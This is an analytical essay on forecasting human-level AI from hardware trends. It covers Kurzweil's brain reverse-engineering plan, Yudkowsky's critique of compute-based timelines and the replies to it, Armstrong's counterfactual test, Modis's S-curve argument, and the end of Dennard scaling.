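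He listed several ways to get it, and called reverse-engineering the brain "the most compelling scenario". Researchers would first map a brain. They could freeze a dying person's brain, preferably just before death, and examine it slice by slice, recording every neuron, every connection and the concentrations of the chemicals that carry signals between them. Scanners outside the skull would improve until they could do similar work on living people. By about 2030, billions of robots the size of blood cells would travel through the brain's capillaries and record it from inside.

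The next step was to work out each region's methods and write programs that used them. Kurzweil did not think this required copying every connection. He estimated that a finished brain holds thousands of trillions of bytes of information, but that the genes specifying its initial design hold only about 100 million bytes once repetition is removed. A brain must therefore consist largely of repeated patterns, with experience supplying the rest. He described a model of part of the human hearing system by the engineer Lloyd Watts as proof that the approach could work. The model followed five parallel pathways known from neurobiology and could locate and identify sounds in real time.

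In a 2001 talk on Edge, Kurzweil called it conservative to expect a complete map of the brain, and mathematical models of all its regions, within thirty years. In his 2005 book he defended the timing with more exponential trends. According to AI Impacts' summary, he argued that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year, that databases of brain information were doubling about as fast, and that working models followed soon after the data. AI Impacts objects that he never expressed this progress in years or compared it with progress in hardware. The objection is serious because he could calculate a date for hardware from a starting level, a target and a doubling time, but for software he had only doubling times, and nobody knew how much scanning would be enough.

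Critics attacked the plan early. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* ridiculed the idea that reverse-engineering the brain would be fairly easy, and *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* complained of cherry-picked trends and "detailed storytelling". Each added detail makes a story less likely to be true as a whole, and the plan, which relied on robots the size of blood cells, had many steps that could fail.

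The skeptics were right about brain science. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has several hundred thousand times as many, and nobody is close to mapping one. But AI could advance without a map of the human brain, and it did.

### What supplied the software instead

Engineers built systems such as GPT-3 from generic networks and trained them by gradient descent. The network starts with random parameters and predicts the next token in a piece of text. Backpropagation then calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the error in that prediction. The training program adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over hundreds of billions of tokens. Nobody writes in the rules of grammar or the methods of any brain region. GPT-3's design, the transformer,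 came from Google researchers working on machine translation in 2017.

Kurzweil expected the software to be ready in the 2020s because brain scanners were improving exponentially, but that improvement played almost no part in the development of deep learning. Two ideas that neuroscience did contribute are older than those scanners. The first artificial neurons, in the 1940s, were simplified versions of real ones, and the convolutional design behind AlexNet goes back to studies of the cat's visual system around 1960.

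His more specific proposals also fared poorly. In the 2012 self-interview he said the algorithms of intelligence would come from "reverse-engineering the human brain". He described the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain where most thinking happens, as a hierarchy of about 300 million pattern recognizers, some for simple shapes and others for qualities such as irony. He wrote that the mathematics closely resembled hierarchical hidden Markov models, which he had helped to develop. A hidden Markov model infers a hidden sequence, such as the words a speaker intended, from a noisy recorded one, such as the sound. AlexNet, also in 2012, succeeded with a different method.

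By early 2018, when he lectured at MIT, Kurzweil was leading a language team at Google and using deep learning inside each module of his hierarchy. In the lecture, *Future of Intelligence*, he credited the recent advances to networks with many layers and to the exponential growth of computing. But he also said that the brain has no backpropagation and "doesn't use deep learning". He thought large networks were weak because they lacked the brain's hierarchy and needed about a billion labeled examples. He considered language especially hard because people could label text only with more text, which the machine would not understand either. He called this a chicken-and-egg problem and concluded that a hierarchical structure was needed.

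The solution came within months. A network that learns by predicting the next word needs no separate labels, because the next word in the text is the right answer. OpenAI trained its first GPT model this way in June 2018, and in October Google released BERT, which learned by filling in missing words. Kurzweil was probably right that understanding language takes some kind of hierarchy, since trained networks do tend to build complex features out of simpler ones. But, in the pattern Sutton described, the networks developed these features during training, and designers did not have to copy the arrangement from the neocortex.

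### Kurzweil's defense

Kurzweil always considered routes other than brain scanning. Since the 1960s he had favored connectionism, which gets intelligence from networks of simple units instead of written rules. His companies' speech recognizers learned from thousands of hours of recordings. In the 2001 essay, before discussing the brain, he described training "massively parallel neural nets", combined with other methods, to understand language. He expected that computers would read and understand documents on their own by the 2010s, and that people could then have them read all the world's literature.

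This describes a language model very well, and he wrote it nineteen years before GPT-3. He also expected that a machine could get a twenty-year education in weeks or days, and that other machines could then copy what it had learned. Companies now train a model once, over weeks or months, and run it on as many computers as they like. The 2018 lecture makes the forecast look less deliberate, since by then he doubted that networks could learn language from plain text alone. Still, he had named both the kind of system and its main source of knowledge.

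In his 2024 book, Kurzweil tells the history of deep learning as a triumph of connectionism. As a teenager in the 1960s he visited Frank Rosenblatt, who had invented the Perceptron, an early neural network. It recognized printed letters but failed when their size or font changed. Rosenblatt told him that adding layers would fix this, though Rosenblatt had not tried it. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a single-layer network cannot solve certain simple problems, and most of the funding disappeared. Kurzweil writes that connectionism had to wait until the mid-2010s, when computing and training examples became cheap enough. He compares it to Leonardo da Vinci's flying machines, which needed lighter and stronger materials. By his figures, the price-performance of computing rose 2.8-billion-fold between 1969 and 2016, doubling about every 18 months.

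This account fits the hardware-bottleneck thesis well, and Kurzweil can fairly claim to have backed the right school long before it succeeded. It also changes the role of the brain. In 2001 he used "reverse-engineering" to mean mapping the brain and extracting its methods, and in 2018 he said that the brain's methods were not those of deep learning. The book nonetheless makes deep learning sound like the reverse-engineering he had predicted, by presenting it as a way of re-creating the powers of the neocortex. If any network that acquires human abilities counts as a reverse-engineered brain, the prediction could hardly have failed.

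The emphasis on cheaper computing also leaves part of the growth unexplained. Kurzweil gives the current doubling time of price-performance as about sixteen months, or a factor of 1.7 a year. But according to David Honigmann's review in the *Spectator*, the book also claims that AI improves by a factor of just over four every year and could be more than 1,000 times as powerful by 2029. Sevilla and colleagues found training compute growing at about that rate, fourfold a year. Over five years, cheaper computing alone would provide a factor of about 13. The remaining factor of nearly 80 must come from elsewhere, mostly from companies spending more. Kurzweil's two explanations for 2029, cheap hardware and knowledge of the brain, would not have led anyone to expect this additional growth.

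Kurzweil therefore foresaw that the successful systems would be networks that learn, acquire much of their knowledge by reading and pass it on by copying. He did not foresee where their design would come from, and until at least 2018 he underestimated what a generic network could learn from plain text. What he got right lends little support to his 2029 date, because he had based the timing of the software on brain scanning.

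## The case that hardware trends cannot date AI at all

Even if chips had become cheaper exactly as Kurzweil predicted, their price might have had little to do with when AI would arrive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this objection in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a series of mostly invented conversations in which a character called Eliezer argues with Moravec in 1988 and with later forecasters up to 2020. Its immediate target was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, but the argument applies to any forecast that starts from the brain's computing power.

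### Three factors and one graph

Yudkowsky is confident that somebody will eventually build AGI. Computers keep getting faster and researchers keep learning how to use them better, so the available computing power rises while the required computing power falls. In the notation of the earlier date formula, the two meet in the first year t when

p(t) × D(t) ≥ R(K(t)).

Here p(t) is the speed that a dollar buys in year t, D(t) is the most that anyone will pay for the machine, K(t) is what researchers know about building minds, and R is the computing power they need at that level of knowledge. Moravec and Kurzweil had a graph of p. They usually fixed D at $1,000 and replaced R(K(t)) with the brain estimate B so that they could solve the equation. Yudkowsky objects that nobody has a graph of K or knows R for any value of K, so the solution gives the date when a machine at the chosen price reaches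 B, not the date of AI. He wrote that the availability of computing power "appears steady when graphed", but the budget, D(t), rose steeply during the deep-learning boom.

Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with dating AI from hardware trends using a joke law, in which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could calculate when the danger begins without knowing today's minimum.

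The computing power required for AI could be almost anything. Yudkowsky suggests that researchers with an unlimited computer but only the knowledge of 1960 might have had to rerun evolution, which would take roughly 10^43 operations. He thinks gradient descent has since cut the requirement by a factor of about 10^10. If price-performance doubles every 18 months, cheaper chips take about 50 years to provide the same factor, which is longer than the forty years covered by Moravec's 1988 forecast. These figures are guesses, but if they are even roughly right, better methods can move the date further than better chips can.

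### Whether the brain's figure carries over

The brain estimate could still stand in for R if a machine needed about as much computing as a brain does. Yudkowsky thinks a good enough designer could build one that needs less. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so neuroscientists have a rule of thumb that anything a person perceives at a glance takes no more than about 100 steps in a row. The brain makes up for this with billions of neurons working at once. One fast processor can do the work of a thousand slow ones by taking their tasks in turn, but the reverse is not always possible, because some steps need the results of earlier ones. Some tasks that take a lot of computing in a brain should therefore take little on a chip.

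He also notes that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than the thermodynamic minimum for its computation, and infers that evolution is unlikely to have found nearly perfect software either. This is weaker support, because neurons can waste energy pumping ions even if the network they form needs few operations.

Yudkowsky's broader argument is that comparing a brain's resources with a computer's would also justify absurd forecasts. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. He expects that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing computation seems more reasonable only because we don't know the details.

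The analogy with electric power shows that matching a brain's use of some resource does not, in general, produce a mind. But AI laboratories never lacked electric power, and their programs for chess, speech and vision improved as computers got faster. This gives forecasters a reason to measure operations rather than watts. It supports a link between computing and ability, but not the assumption that machines will match human ability when they match the brain's rate of operations.

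ESRogs, a commenter on Yudkowsky's dialogue, proposed estimating the difference between brains and machines. Researchers could compare how much computing AI systems and people use across many tasks, and track how the ratio changes. The ratio would be useful if it stayed within a factor of a hundred or so. The earlier comparison between AlexNet and a honeybee shows how hard it is to find tasks for measuring it.

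### The exchange with the imaginary Moravec

In the 1988 scene of *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the imaginary Moravec says his estimate is accurate to within a factor of a thousand, or only ten years of Moore's law, so at worst AI would arrive in 2020 instead of 2010. Eliezer replies that the same error in the other direction would put it in 2000. At the 18-month doubling time implied by the real Moravec's book, a thousandfold error shifts the date by fifteen years, so even this error range is too narrow.

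The Moravec character then argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with the same amount of computing should not find it very hard to do the same. Eliezer answers that by this theory the supercomputers of 1988 should already match the vision and agility of spiders. The real Moravec had a good reply, which the character does not give. Nobody was using supercomputers to control robots, and robotics laboratories had been limited to about 1 MIPS for decades. In 2004 Moravec rated a self-navigating vehicle with a billion operations per second at about the brainpower of a guppy, so on his account robots were roughly as capable as their computers allowed.

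Another character, Humbali, tries to save the estimate by widening it. He argues that AGI is surely unlikely while the best supercomputers manage only ten million operations per second, and likely once they reach ten quintillion. Eliezer answers that a range so wide is more likely to contain the truth by coincidence. It covers twelve powers of ten, or 60 years of progress if computing power doubles every 18 months.

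Yudkowsky defends Moravec against one modern criticism, that he should have counted the computing needed to train a mind as well as to run it. In 1988 programmers wrote a chess program, tuned it a little and ran it. Even in 2007 the leading entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 models, because its makers had no standard way to use much more computing to build one much better model. Moravec expected robots to learn on factory supercomputers, but he could not have known that training would come to account for most of the computing.

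Yudkowsky says that brain-based estimates tell us almost nothing about when AGI will come, but also that they predictably put it too late. His opponents in the dialogue point out the tension: if better methods make the estimate an upper bound, it does tell us something. The Eliezer character concedes that there is "some justice" in this and separates the two claims. He maintains that the method is uninformative, and he thinks on other grounds that Cotra's dates are too late.

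### What Moravec predicted in 1988

The dialogue opens with Moravec predicting strong AI for "2010 or thereabouts". If he had made that prediction in *Mind Children*, it would be a clear failure of the method, but several readers said that he had not.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, traced the claim in Yudkowsky's dialogue to the book's forecast that a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10 teraops before 2010. That forecast was about hardware. Christiano took the surrounding text to mean that AI would transform the world between 2010 and 2030, with a wide margin of error. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, reported that another reader had found the heading "Human equivalence in 40 years" on page 68, which means 2028. Kokotajlo then looked through the book and found no earlier date for human-level AI.

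The published description of Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) puts human equivalence in machines within forty years, and Kirkus Reviews in 1988 quoted the book's opening claim that robots with human intelligence would be common "within fifty years". Moravec recalled in 2004 that by the mid-1980s "even an AI supercomputer seemed unlikely". Since he did not expect AI researchers to get a $10 million machine, he had no reason in 1988 to expect AI as soon as such a machine was fast enough.

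The pseudonymous essayist Gwern made a similar point about the 1998 paper, which treats cheap hardware as a precondition for research that comes afterward. Yudkowsky replied that Moravec might have revised his argument between 1988 and 1998, after his earlier date had begun to look less likely. That would be a fair answer if the 1998 paper were the only evidence, but the 1988 book already gives forty years, which is not the prediction Yudkowsky attributed to it.

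People have confused Moravec's hardware dates with his AI dates since at least 1999. Atkins (1999), in *Re: Hans Moravec*, replied to a mailing-list writer who had concluded that Moravec pushed AI back by ten to thirty years. The writer had compared the hardware dates in *Mind Children* with Moravec's newer date of 2040 for human-level machines. Moravec had moved his date for human-level machines by twelve years, from 2028 to 2040.

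Moravec did name 2010, but ten years before *Mind Children* and mostly for a different reason. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, Moravec (1978) compared technology with evolution. Evolution went from the first neurons to worms, then to simple vertebrates, then to humans, in steps of about 300 million years each. Engineers had electronic switches by 1920, computers by 1950 and, he thought, semi-intelligent machines by 1980, so another thirty-year step would bring truly smart machines by 2010. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, another of his essays from the late 1970s, said that hardware could match the brain within ten years and that human equivalence might follow "perhaps by the next decade". Those forecasts failed, and the view Yudkowsky attacks is closer to them than to *Mind Children*.

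Yudkowsky also cites Platt's law, a half-serious rule that forecasters always put AI thirty years away. Moravec's forecasts fit it fairly well. His date was 32 years away in one of the 1978 essays and about forty years away in both 1988 and the late 1990s, so it moved later about as fast as time passed. Kurzweil's 2029 was thirty years away when he announced it, but he has kept that date ever since, which doesn't fit the rule.

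Christiano objected mainly to the word "never" in the subtitle, "The Trick That Never Works". He argued that anyone who says a forecasting method has failed should compare it with the alternatives, and that forecasts based on computing power had done relatively well. Yudkowsky acknowledges in the dialogue that in 1999, as a teenager, he called 2020 the most realistic date for an AI that improves itself beyond human level. Another commenter, habryka, answered that a critic can show a method is unsound without having a better one. That holds for the argument about unknown requirements, but a claim about track records does need a comparison, and the date Moravec forecast in 1988 has not yet passed.

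### Why compute might still deserve most of the attention

The most substantial reply came from Carl Shulman, who has worked on AI forecasting for many years. AI progress depends on computing power, researchers' work and elapsed time. Computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude over the history of the field, but human labor by only a few. Shulman would include all three in a forecast and give compute "pride of place", because it has changed most. Compute also helps indirectly, by letting researchers run more experiments and making it worthwhile to try methods that would have been useless on slower machines.

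Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, objected that the amount of research labor determines how fast algorithms improve, not how good they already are. A field with a constant number of researchers still accumulates knowledge each year. She doubted that older methods could match the Go program AlphaGo or GPT-3 with any reasonable amount of extra computing. Mark Xu, another commenter, suggested that each algorithm benefits from more computing only up to a point, and that new algorithms mostly raise that point. Old methods could then be hopeless on modern hardware even though hardware had determined the pace of progress. But Xu's explanation holds only if researchers find the next algorithm soon after hardware becomes fast enough to benefit from it. The 107 models in the Netflix entry suggest that the algorithm sometimes comes later.

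Shulman also dealt with the unknown requirement by spreading probability evenly over the plausible orders of magnitude. Suppose someone in 2021 thought the training compute for AGI was equally likely to fall in any power of ten between 10^24 and 10^36 operations. If the largest training runs start at the bottom of that range and grow fourfold a year, they cover 0.6 powers of ten annually, and the chance of reaching the requirement is about 5% a year. If they double only every two years, the chance is just over 1% a year. Over ten years, the chances are 50% and about 13%.

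A growth rate is evidence about timing even for someone who doesn't know exactly how much computing AI requires. AI is more likely to arrive in years when computing grows quickly, and Shulman gave extra weight to the coming decade because companies were increasing their spending so fast. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that the ends of the range of possible requirements are also guesses, and that new methods keep changing how much computing is needed. The calculation gives a probability for each year but cannot single out 2029. It also depends on growth in the total computing used for training, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil extrapolated the price of a machine for one buyer.

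### Changing history to test a trend

Yudkowsky's objection concerns what forecasters do not know. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed using known history to check a trend model. His *Counterfactual resiliency test for non-causal models* considers models that extend a past trend without explaining its cause. The test is to imagine plausible changes to history that would alter the trend, and therefore the prediction, but not the real outcome, or that would alter the outcome but not the trend. If either kind of change is easy to find, the model is probably missing something that matters.

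Armstrong's preliminary example is a theory that Western domination had to come four centuries after Martin Luther published his theses in 1517. An asteroid landing in the English Channel would have made the prediction false without changing the theory's input. A defender would object that the theory obviously assumed no asteroids. Armstrong welcomes such objections because they make people state assumptions they had left out.

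Armstrong judged that Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns fails when we imagine history going differently. Kurzweil's trend covers the whole history of life, so Armstrong could imagine different climates, asteroid strikes and continental movements, any of which could have made evolution faster or slower. He also imagined important technical discoveries coming earlier, which could have produced AI much sooner. Moore's law did better when Armstrong imagined Intel going bankrupt early or nobody inventing photolithography, the process that prints circuits on chips. He did not think either would clearly have stopped the trend.

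Commenters thought Armstrong had been gentler with Moore's law than with the grander theories, and pointed out that it had been through about 25 doublings, far more repetitions than those theories could offer. Armstrong replied that a model which claims to hold across mass extinctions should hold through a few more of them. Moore's law makes a narrower claim, so its tests are narrower too, and he allowed that a worldwide communist takeover might have broken it. He also admitted that nobody really knows what causes Moore's law, which makes his test somewhat lenient, because it is hard to imagine what would break a trend one does not understand.

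The 1990s forecasts do not need the history of life, so it is fairer to test the two parts that produced their dates: the falling price of computing and the step from that price to a date for AI. The price trend has been robust, continuing through the Depression, two world wars and several changes of technology, though its speed varied. The step from price to date is much weaker. If chip prices had followed exactly the same path, but a government had given neural-network researchers the largest supercomputers of the 1990s and paid for labeled photographs, deep learning might have taken off ten years earlier. If nobody had paid for giant training runs, as in the case considered earlier, GPT-3 would probably have come years later. A forecaster looking only at prices would give the same date in both of these cases as in the actual history.

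If chips had been four times as expensive in 2020, Kurzweil's hardware date would have been about two years later, but OpenAI could still have released GPT-3 at about the same time. By outside estimates, the model cost a few million dollars to train, and Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, so the company could have paid four times as much.

### If AI arrives on the predicted date

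If a system meeting Kurzweil's definition of human-level AI appeared in 2029, the claim that the trick never works would be hard to defend as a statement about track records. Kurzweil would have been right thirty years ahead, and Moravec's 1988 forecast would have been off by a year. Yudkowsky's argument about the unknown requirement would still stand, because a correct date would not supply the missing graphs. In his imagined dialogue, Eliezer tells Moravec that AI could well arrive in 2010 even though the reasoning for that date is broken.

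The arrival of AGI would, however, show how much compute it required given what researchers knew at the time. If the largest training runs keep growing fourfold a year from the 10^26 operations they passed in 2025, they will reach about 3×10^28 in 2029, which is thousands to hundreds of thousands of times the earlier estimate for thirty years of human thinking. An AGI trained on that scale would support Yudkowsky's view that the brain's figure is a poor guide to what a machine needs, and Shulman's more modest view that AGI was likely to come while compute was passing rapidly through the plausible range.

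Yudkowsky's technical guesses have a mixed record. He suspected that a GPT model scaled up to the size of a brain would level off at about the ability he imagined GPT-4 would have. He also did not expect much from mixture-of-experts, a design that activates only part of a network for each token, and said he would not have mentioned it if he had thought it promising. Developers have since built models far more capable than GPT-4, and many of them use mixture-of-experts. But developers also changed their training methods, so nobody has tested his guess about the original method. His more general prediction, that engineers would find more efficient methods than forecasters assumed, has held up better than his guesses about particular methods.

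Armstrong's objection would hold even if AI arrived in 2029, as Kurzweil predicted. Its arrival would have depended on companies deciding to pay for enormous training runs, and Kurzweil's price curve would have looked the same if they had refused.

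## The case that exponentials level off, and the end of Dennard scaling

Yudkowsky and Armstrong doubted that chip prices could give a date for AI, but neither said much about the possibility that the price trend itself might end. Theodore Modis, a physicist turned business forecaster, stressed that possibility. He holds that nothing grows exponentially for long, and that an apparent exponential is the early part of an S-shaped curve with a ceiling. *The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2006) reviews Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. One of the book's central charts used a list of turning points in cosmic and human history that Modis had compiled. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) sets out his full argument.

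### The ceiling that early data cannot show

The usual S-curve is the logistic curve. It describes a quantity X whose growth is proportional both to the growth so far and to the growth that remains:

dX/dt = α × X × (1 − X/M)

The solution is

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t0))).

M is the ceiling, α is the early growth rate, and t0 is the midpoint, when X has reached half its ceiling and is growing fastest. Biologists use the formula to model rabbit populations in a fenced field. While X is far below M, the bracket in the first equation is close to 1, so growth is almost exactly exponential.

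Suppose two technologies start at 1 and at first double every two years, but one has a ceiling of 1,000 and the other a ceiling of 1,000,000.

| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 31 | 32 | 32 |
| 20 | 506 | 1,023 | 1,024 |
| 30 | 970 | 31,728 | 32,768 |

After ten years, the two technologies differ in speed per dollar by 3%. Computers sold in the same year differ by far more than that, so nobody plotting them could tell which curve they were on. After thirty years, one technology offers 33 times the speed per dollar of the other.

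*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains that early data on an S-curve reveal its growth rate but almost nothing about its ceiling, while data from after the midpoint reveal the ceiling but little about the growth rate. Some S-curves are exactly exponential up to half their ceiling, so even perfect early measurements would not show where they level off. People who fit S-curves tend to put the turning point close to the present. For example, forecasters have predicted for decades that world oil production was about to peak. In July 2020, a peer-reviewed paper predicted about 14 million Covid infections worldwide in total, but there had been at least ten times as many by September 2021.

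In Modis's chapter, a logistic curve fitted to world population since 1900 levels off at around 10 billion. A curve fitted to data since the time of Christ levels off at 1.75 trillion, around the year 2700. Modis warns that the second figure is very uncertain and suggests that the first curve could be one step in the second. Even so, the forecast ceiling differs more than a hundredfold depending on which period is fitted.

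He therefore estimated technology's ceiling another way. He wrote that a process cannot seriously affect society until it has completed about 10% of its growth. If a technology already matters, its ceiling should be at most about 14 times its present level. Computing doesn't fit this rule. Computers had already changed banking, science and office work by 1990, when $1,000 bought about 1 MIPS. By Kurzweil's data, the same sum bought about a hundred million times as much in 2023.

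### Kurzweil's successive technologies

Kurzweil agreed with much of this. In his 2001 essay, he wrote that each technology follows an S-curve, but that a new one takes over as the old one nears its limit, so the overall trend remains exponential. By his count this had happened four times in computing, as engineers moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. A rabbit population stops growing when it runs out of food and space, but he argued that technology depends mainly on knowledge and tools, which keep accumulating.

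Kurzweil accepted that physics sets a final limit on computing but thought computers would not approach it this century. *The future of growth*, an essay that expects growth to level off, quotes an estimate that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most 10^51 operations per second. At the pace of Moore's law, computers would take 250 years to reach that limit. Since Kurzweil's figure for the brain is about 10^16, the limit could be far too high to affect his forecast.

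In support, Moravec recalled that in the mid-1970s, when the finest details on chips were about 3 micrometers across, experienced engineers listed reasons why miniaturization had to end, including heat and stray electric charges. Manufacturers solved these problems with methods that had existed in laboratories for years. In 1996 there were new warnings that progress might last only another decade, because transistors would overheat and electrons would tunnel through barriers too thin to stop them. Moravec expected laboratories to provide solutions again.

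Modis replies to Kurzweil that a series of small S-curves adds up to a large one, which also levels off. Oil and aircraft show that either man can be right. Modis used American oil production, which had been declining since the 1970s, as a model case of an S-curve. Then fracking opened up new deposits, and in 2018 yearly production passed its 1970 record, much as Kurzweil's theory would suggest. Scott Alexander's essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) describes several generations of aircraft engines, from propellers to jets and ramjets, each taking over from the last. But the airspeed record has stood at about 3,500 kilometers per hour since 1976 because nobody has had enough reason to pay for anything faster, which shows that a succession of technologies can end long before it reaches a physical limit.

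### Why smaller transistors stopped running faster

The warnings of 1996 came true almost on schedule. Until then chipmakers had benefited from a rule that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out in 1974. A transistor is a switch, and each time it switches it has to charge or discharge a tiny amount of capacitance. The power this takes is roughly

power = C × V² × f,

where C is the capacitance, V the voltage and f the number of switches per second.

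In Dennard scaling, engineers shrink all of a transistor's dimensions and its voltage to 0.7 times their old values. This halves the transistor's area, reduces its capacitance to 0.7 of its old value, and lets it switch 1.4 times as fast. Its power is proportional to its capacitance times the square of its voltage times its switching speed, so it falls by about half. A chip of the same size can therefore hold twice as many transistors and run 1.4 times as fast without getting any hotter.

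Kurzweil assumed an even larger speed gain in his 2001 essay. He wrote that when the number of transistors doubles, the circuits also run twice as fast because electrons have less distance to travel, so computing power quadruples. The distance shrinks by only 30%. Designers in the 1990s made up much of the difference by dividing each instruction into more and shorter steps, but this method also has limits.

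Dennard scaling failed because engineers could not keep lowering the voltage. A transistor turns off when the voltage on its gate, the control electrode, drops below a threshold, but a little current still leaks through. At room temperature, the gate voltage must fall another 60 millivolts to cut this leakage tenfold, even in an ideal conventional transistor. This limit comes from the heat energy of the electrons, so making the transistor smaller doesn't help. Real chips in the early 2000s needed closer to 100 millivolts. Lowering the threshold by 0.2 volts would have multiplied the leakage about a hundredfold, and these chips had hundreds of millions of transistors that leaked even when idle.

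Electrons also began to tunnel through the insulation under the gate, which by then was only about five atoms thick. Manufacturers largely solved this problem with new insulating materials from 2007 onward, but the leakage below the threshold voltage remained. Supply voltages fell from 5 volts in the 1980s to a little over 1 volt by 2005, but have fallen only a few tenths of a volt since.

With the voltage stuck, smaller and faster transistors use as much power as the larger ones they replace, so the heat from each square millimeter doubles with every generation. Desktop processors already gave off about 100 watts, roughly the most a fan could carry away at a reasonable cost, so manufacturers stopped raising the clock speed. Intel's fastest desktop processors went from 33 megahertz in 1990 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, a factor of 115. Twenty years later they reached 6.2 gigahertz in short bursts,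 whereas at the earlier pace they would have reached about 3,300 gigahertz.

Designers could still get more work out of each clock tick, but growth in single-thread performance, the speed at which a processor runs one sequence of instructions, also slowed. John Hennessy and David Patterson, in their standard textbook on computer design, put this growth at 52% a year from 1986 to 2003, 23% a year until 2011 and 12% a year until 2015. The doubling time went from 20 months to about six years. Modis would have found a clear S-curve if he had chosen clock speed as his measure of computing.

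### What chipmakers did instead

Transistors kept shrinking after 2005, so manufacturers could fit more of them on a chip, but could not run them much faster. Intel and AMD began selling desktop chips with two processors, or cores, and later with dozens. Extra cores help only if programmers can divide the work among them. If a tenth of a program has to run one step at a time, a hundred cores speed it up only about ninefold.

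Designers of graphics processors took the idea much further. Drawing an image means doing the same arithmetic for millions of points, so they left out most of the circuitry that makes a single thread fast and filled the space with simple arithmetic units. In 2007 Nvidia released software that let programmers use these chips for other kinds of work, and in 2012 Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on two of them.

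Most of a neural network's computation is multiplying matrices, or tables of numbers, and the next step was to build circuits for that one job. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, in use from 2015, had a grid of 65,536 multipliers. Each multiplier passes numbers straight to its neighbors, so the chip can fetch a number from memory once and use it many times. Multiplying less precise numbers also takes less silicon and energy, and AI chips have gone from 32 bits per number to 16, 8 and 4.

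Companies also linked chips together. Microsoft's 2020 supercomputer for OpenAI had 10,000 graphics processors, and in 2024 Elon Musk's xAI built one with 100,000.

Nvidia's V100 and H100, released five years apart, show how well this worked and how much more power it required. The two chips have almost exactly the same area, about 8 square centimeters. The H100 performs eight times as many 16-bit matrix operations per second, but it uses 700 watts instead of 300. Under Dennard scaling, a chip of the same area would still have used 300 watts.

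### A new paradigm or a slower substitute

Kurzweil could fairly claim these chips as his next paradigm. In his 2001 essay, he pointed out that the brain's connections are extremely slow and that its power comes from using so many at once. A graphics processor also gets its power from doing many calculations at once. He was also right that special hardware would make neural-network calculations more efficient, though not by the factor of 100 he assumed. The H100 is about 15 times as fast at 16-bit matrix arithmetic as at ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and about 30 times as fast at 8 bits.

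However, these chips still use silicon transistors, made by the same photographic process as before. Kurzweil expected the sixth paradigm to be three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes. Manufacturers do now stack memory in many layers, but processors remain mostly flat, partly because heat doesn't easily escape from the middle of a stack. Moravec expected switches based on quantum interference to work at room temperature once they were about 0.01 micrometers across, possibly at a thousand times the speed. Transistors now have parts that small, but they are still conventional.

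Earlier changes in hardware, such as the move from vacuum tubes to transistors, also sped up every program, while a graphics processor doesn't speed up a program that must run one step at a time. AI benefited because neural networks need parallel arithmetic, which was still getting cheaper. This was partly luck, but researchers also pursued methods that ran well on the chips they could buy. If progress in AI had instead depended on long chains of logical steps, as many researchers expected in the 1980s, it would have slowed along with growth in single-thread performance.

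Linking chips together should not count as a new paradigm. Ten thousand processors cost at least ten thousand times as much as one, and they lose some time waiting for each other's results. In the date formula, better chips raise p, the speed that a dollar buys, while a bigger cluster raises only D, the budget. Multicore chips, graphics processors and matrix units continued Kurzweil's trend for work that can be divided up, though it would take price measurements to show whether they kept to his pace. The growth of giant clusters is a separate trend that can continue only while someone funds it.

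### How the critics' own forecasts turned out

Modis made forecasts specific enough to check, which is to his credit. Most of those in his 2012 chapter failed.

| Forecast by Modis | What happened |
|---|---|
| The number of transistors in a processor would rise less than eightfold over the next three chip generations and level off by the late 2020s | Intel's Poulson, the 2012 chip he named as evidence for the S-curve, had 3.1 billion. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop chip from 2023 that includes a graphics processor, had 92 billion |
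| Internet use would level off at 72% of people in the US and, within ten years, at 33% outside the US and the European Union | By 2022 it was above 90% in the US and about 60% outside the two |
| US economic growth would slow progressively from 2013 | It averaged about 2.5% a year from 2013 to 2024, faster than from 2000 to 2012 |
| AIDS would level off at 2.3% of US deaths in the late 1990s (from data up to 1988) | It peaked at about 2% in the mid-1990s, then fell as better drugs arrived |

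The AIDS forecast probably worked because Modis made it near the midpoint of the curve. Sandberg and colleagues found that S-curve fits become reliable only around that point, and in 1988 the disease already caused about 1% of American deaths, nearly half of its eventual peak. Modis made his forecasts for transistors and internet users too early in their growth.

Modis's forecasts of historical turning points are harder to score. He treated all major milestones as equally important, so that shorter gaps between them mean faster change. He then fitted an exponential and a logistic curve to 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet in 1995. The exponential predicted five more by 2021, while the logistic put the next one in 2033 and the one after that in 2078. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) reported that none of the five had appeared.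 *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) counted the emergence of AI in 2023 as the next milestone, ten years earlier than his logistic forecast, and put the following one at about 2050. The exponential forecast did worse, since it put this milestone in 2009 and four more soon after. But Modis decides what counts as a milestone, and adding the smartphone would change the result.

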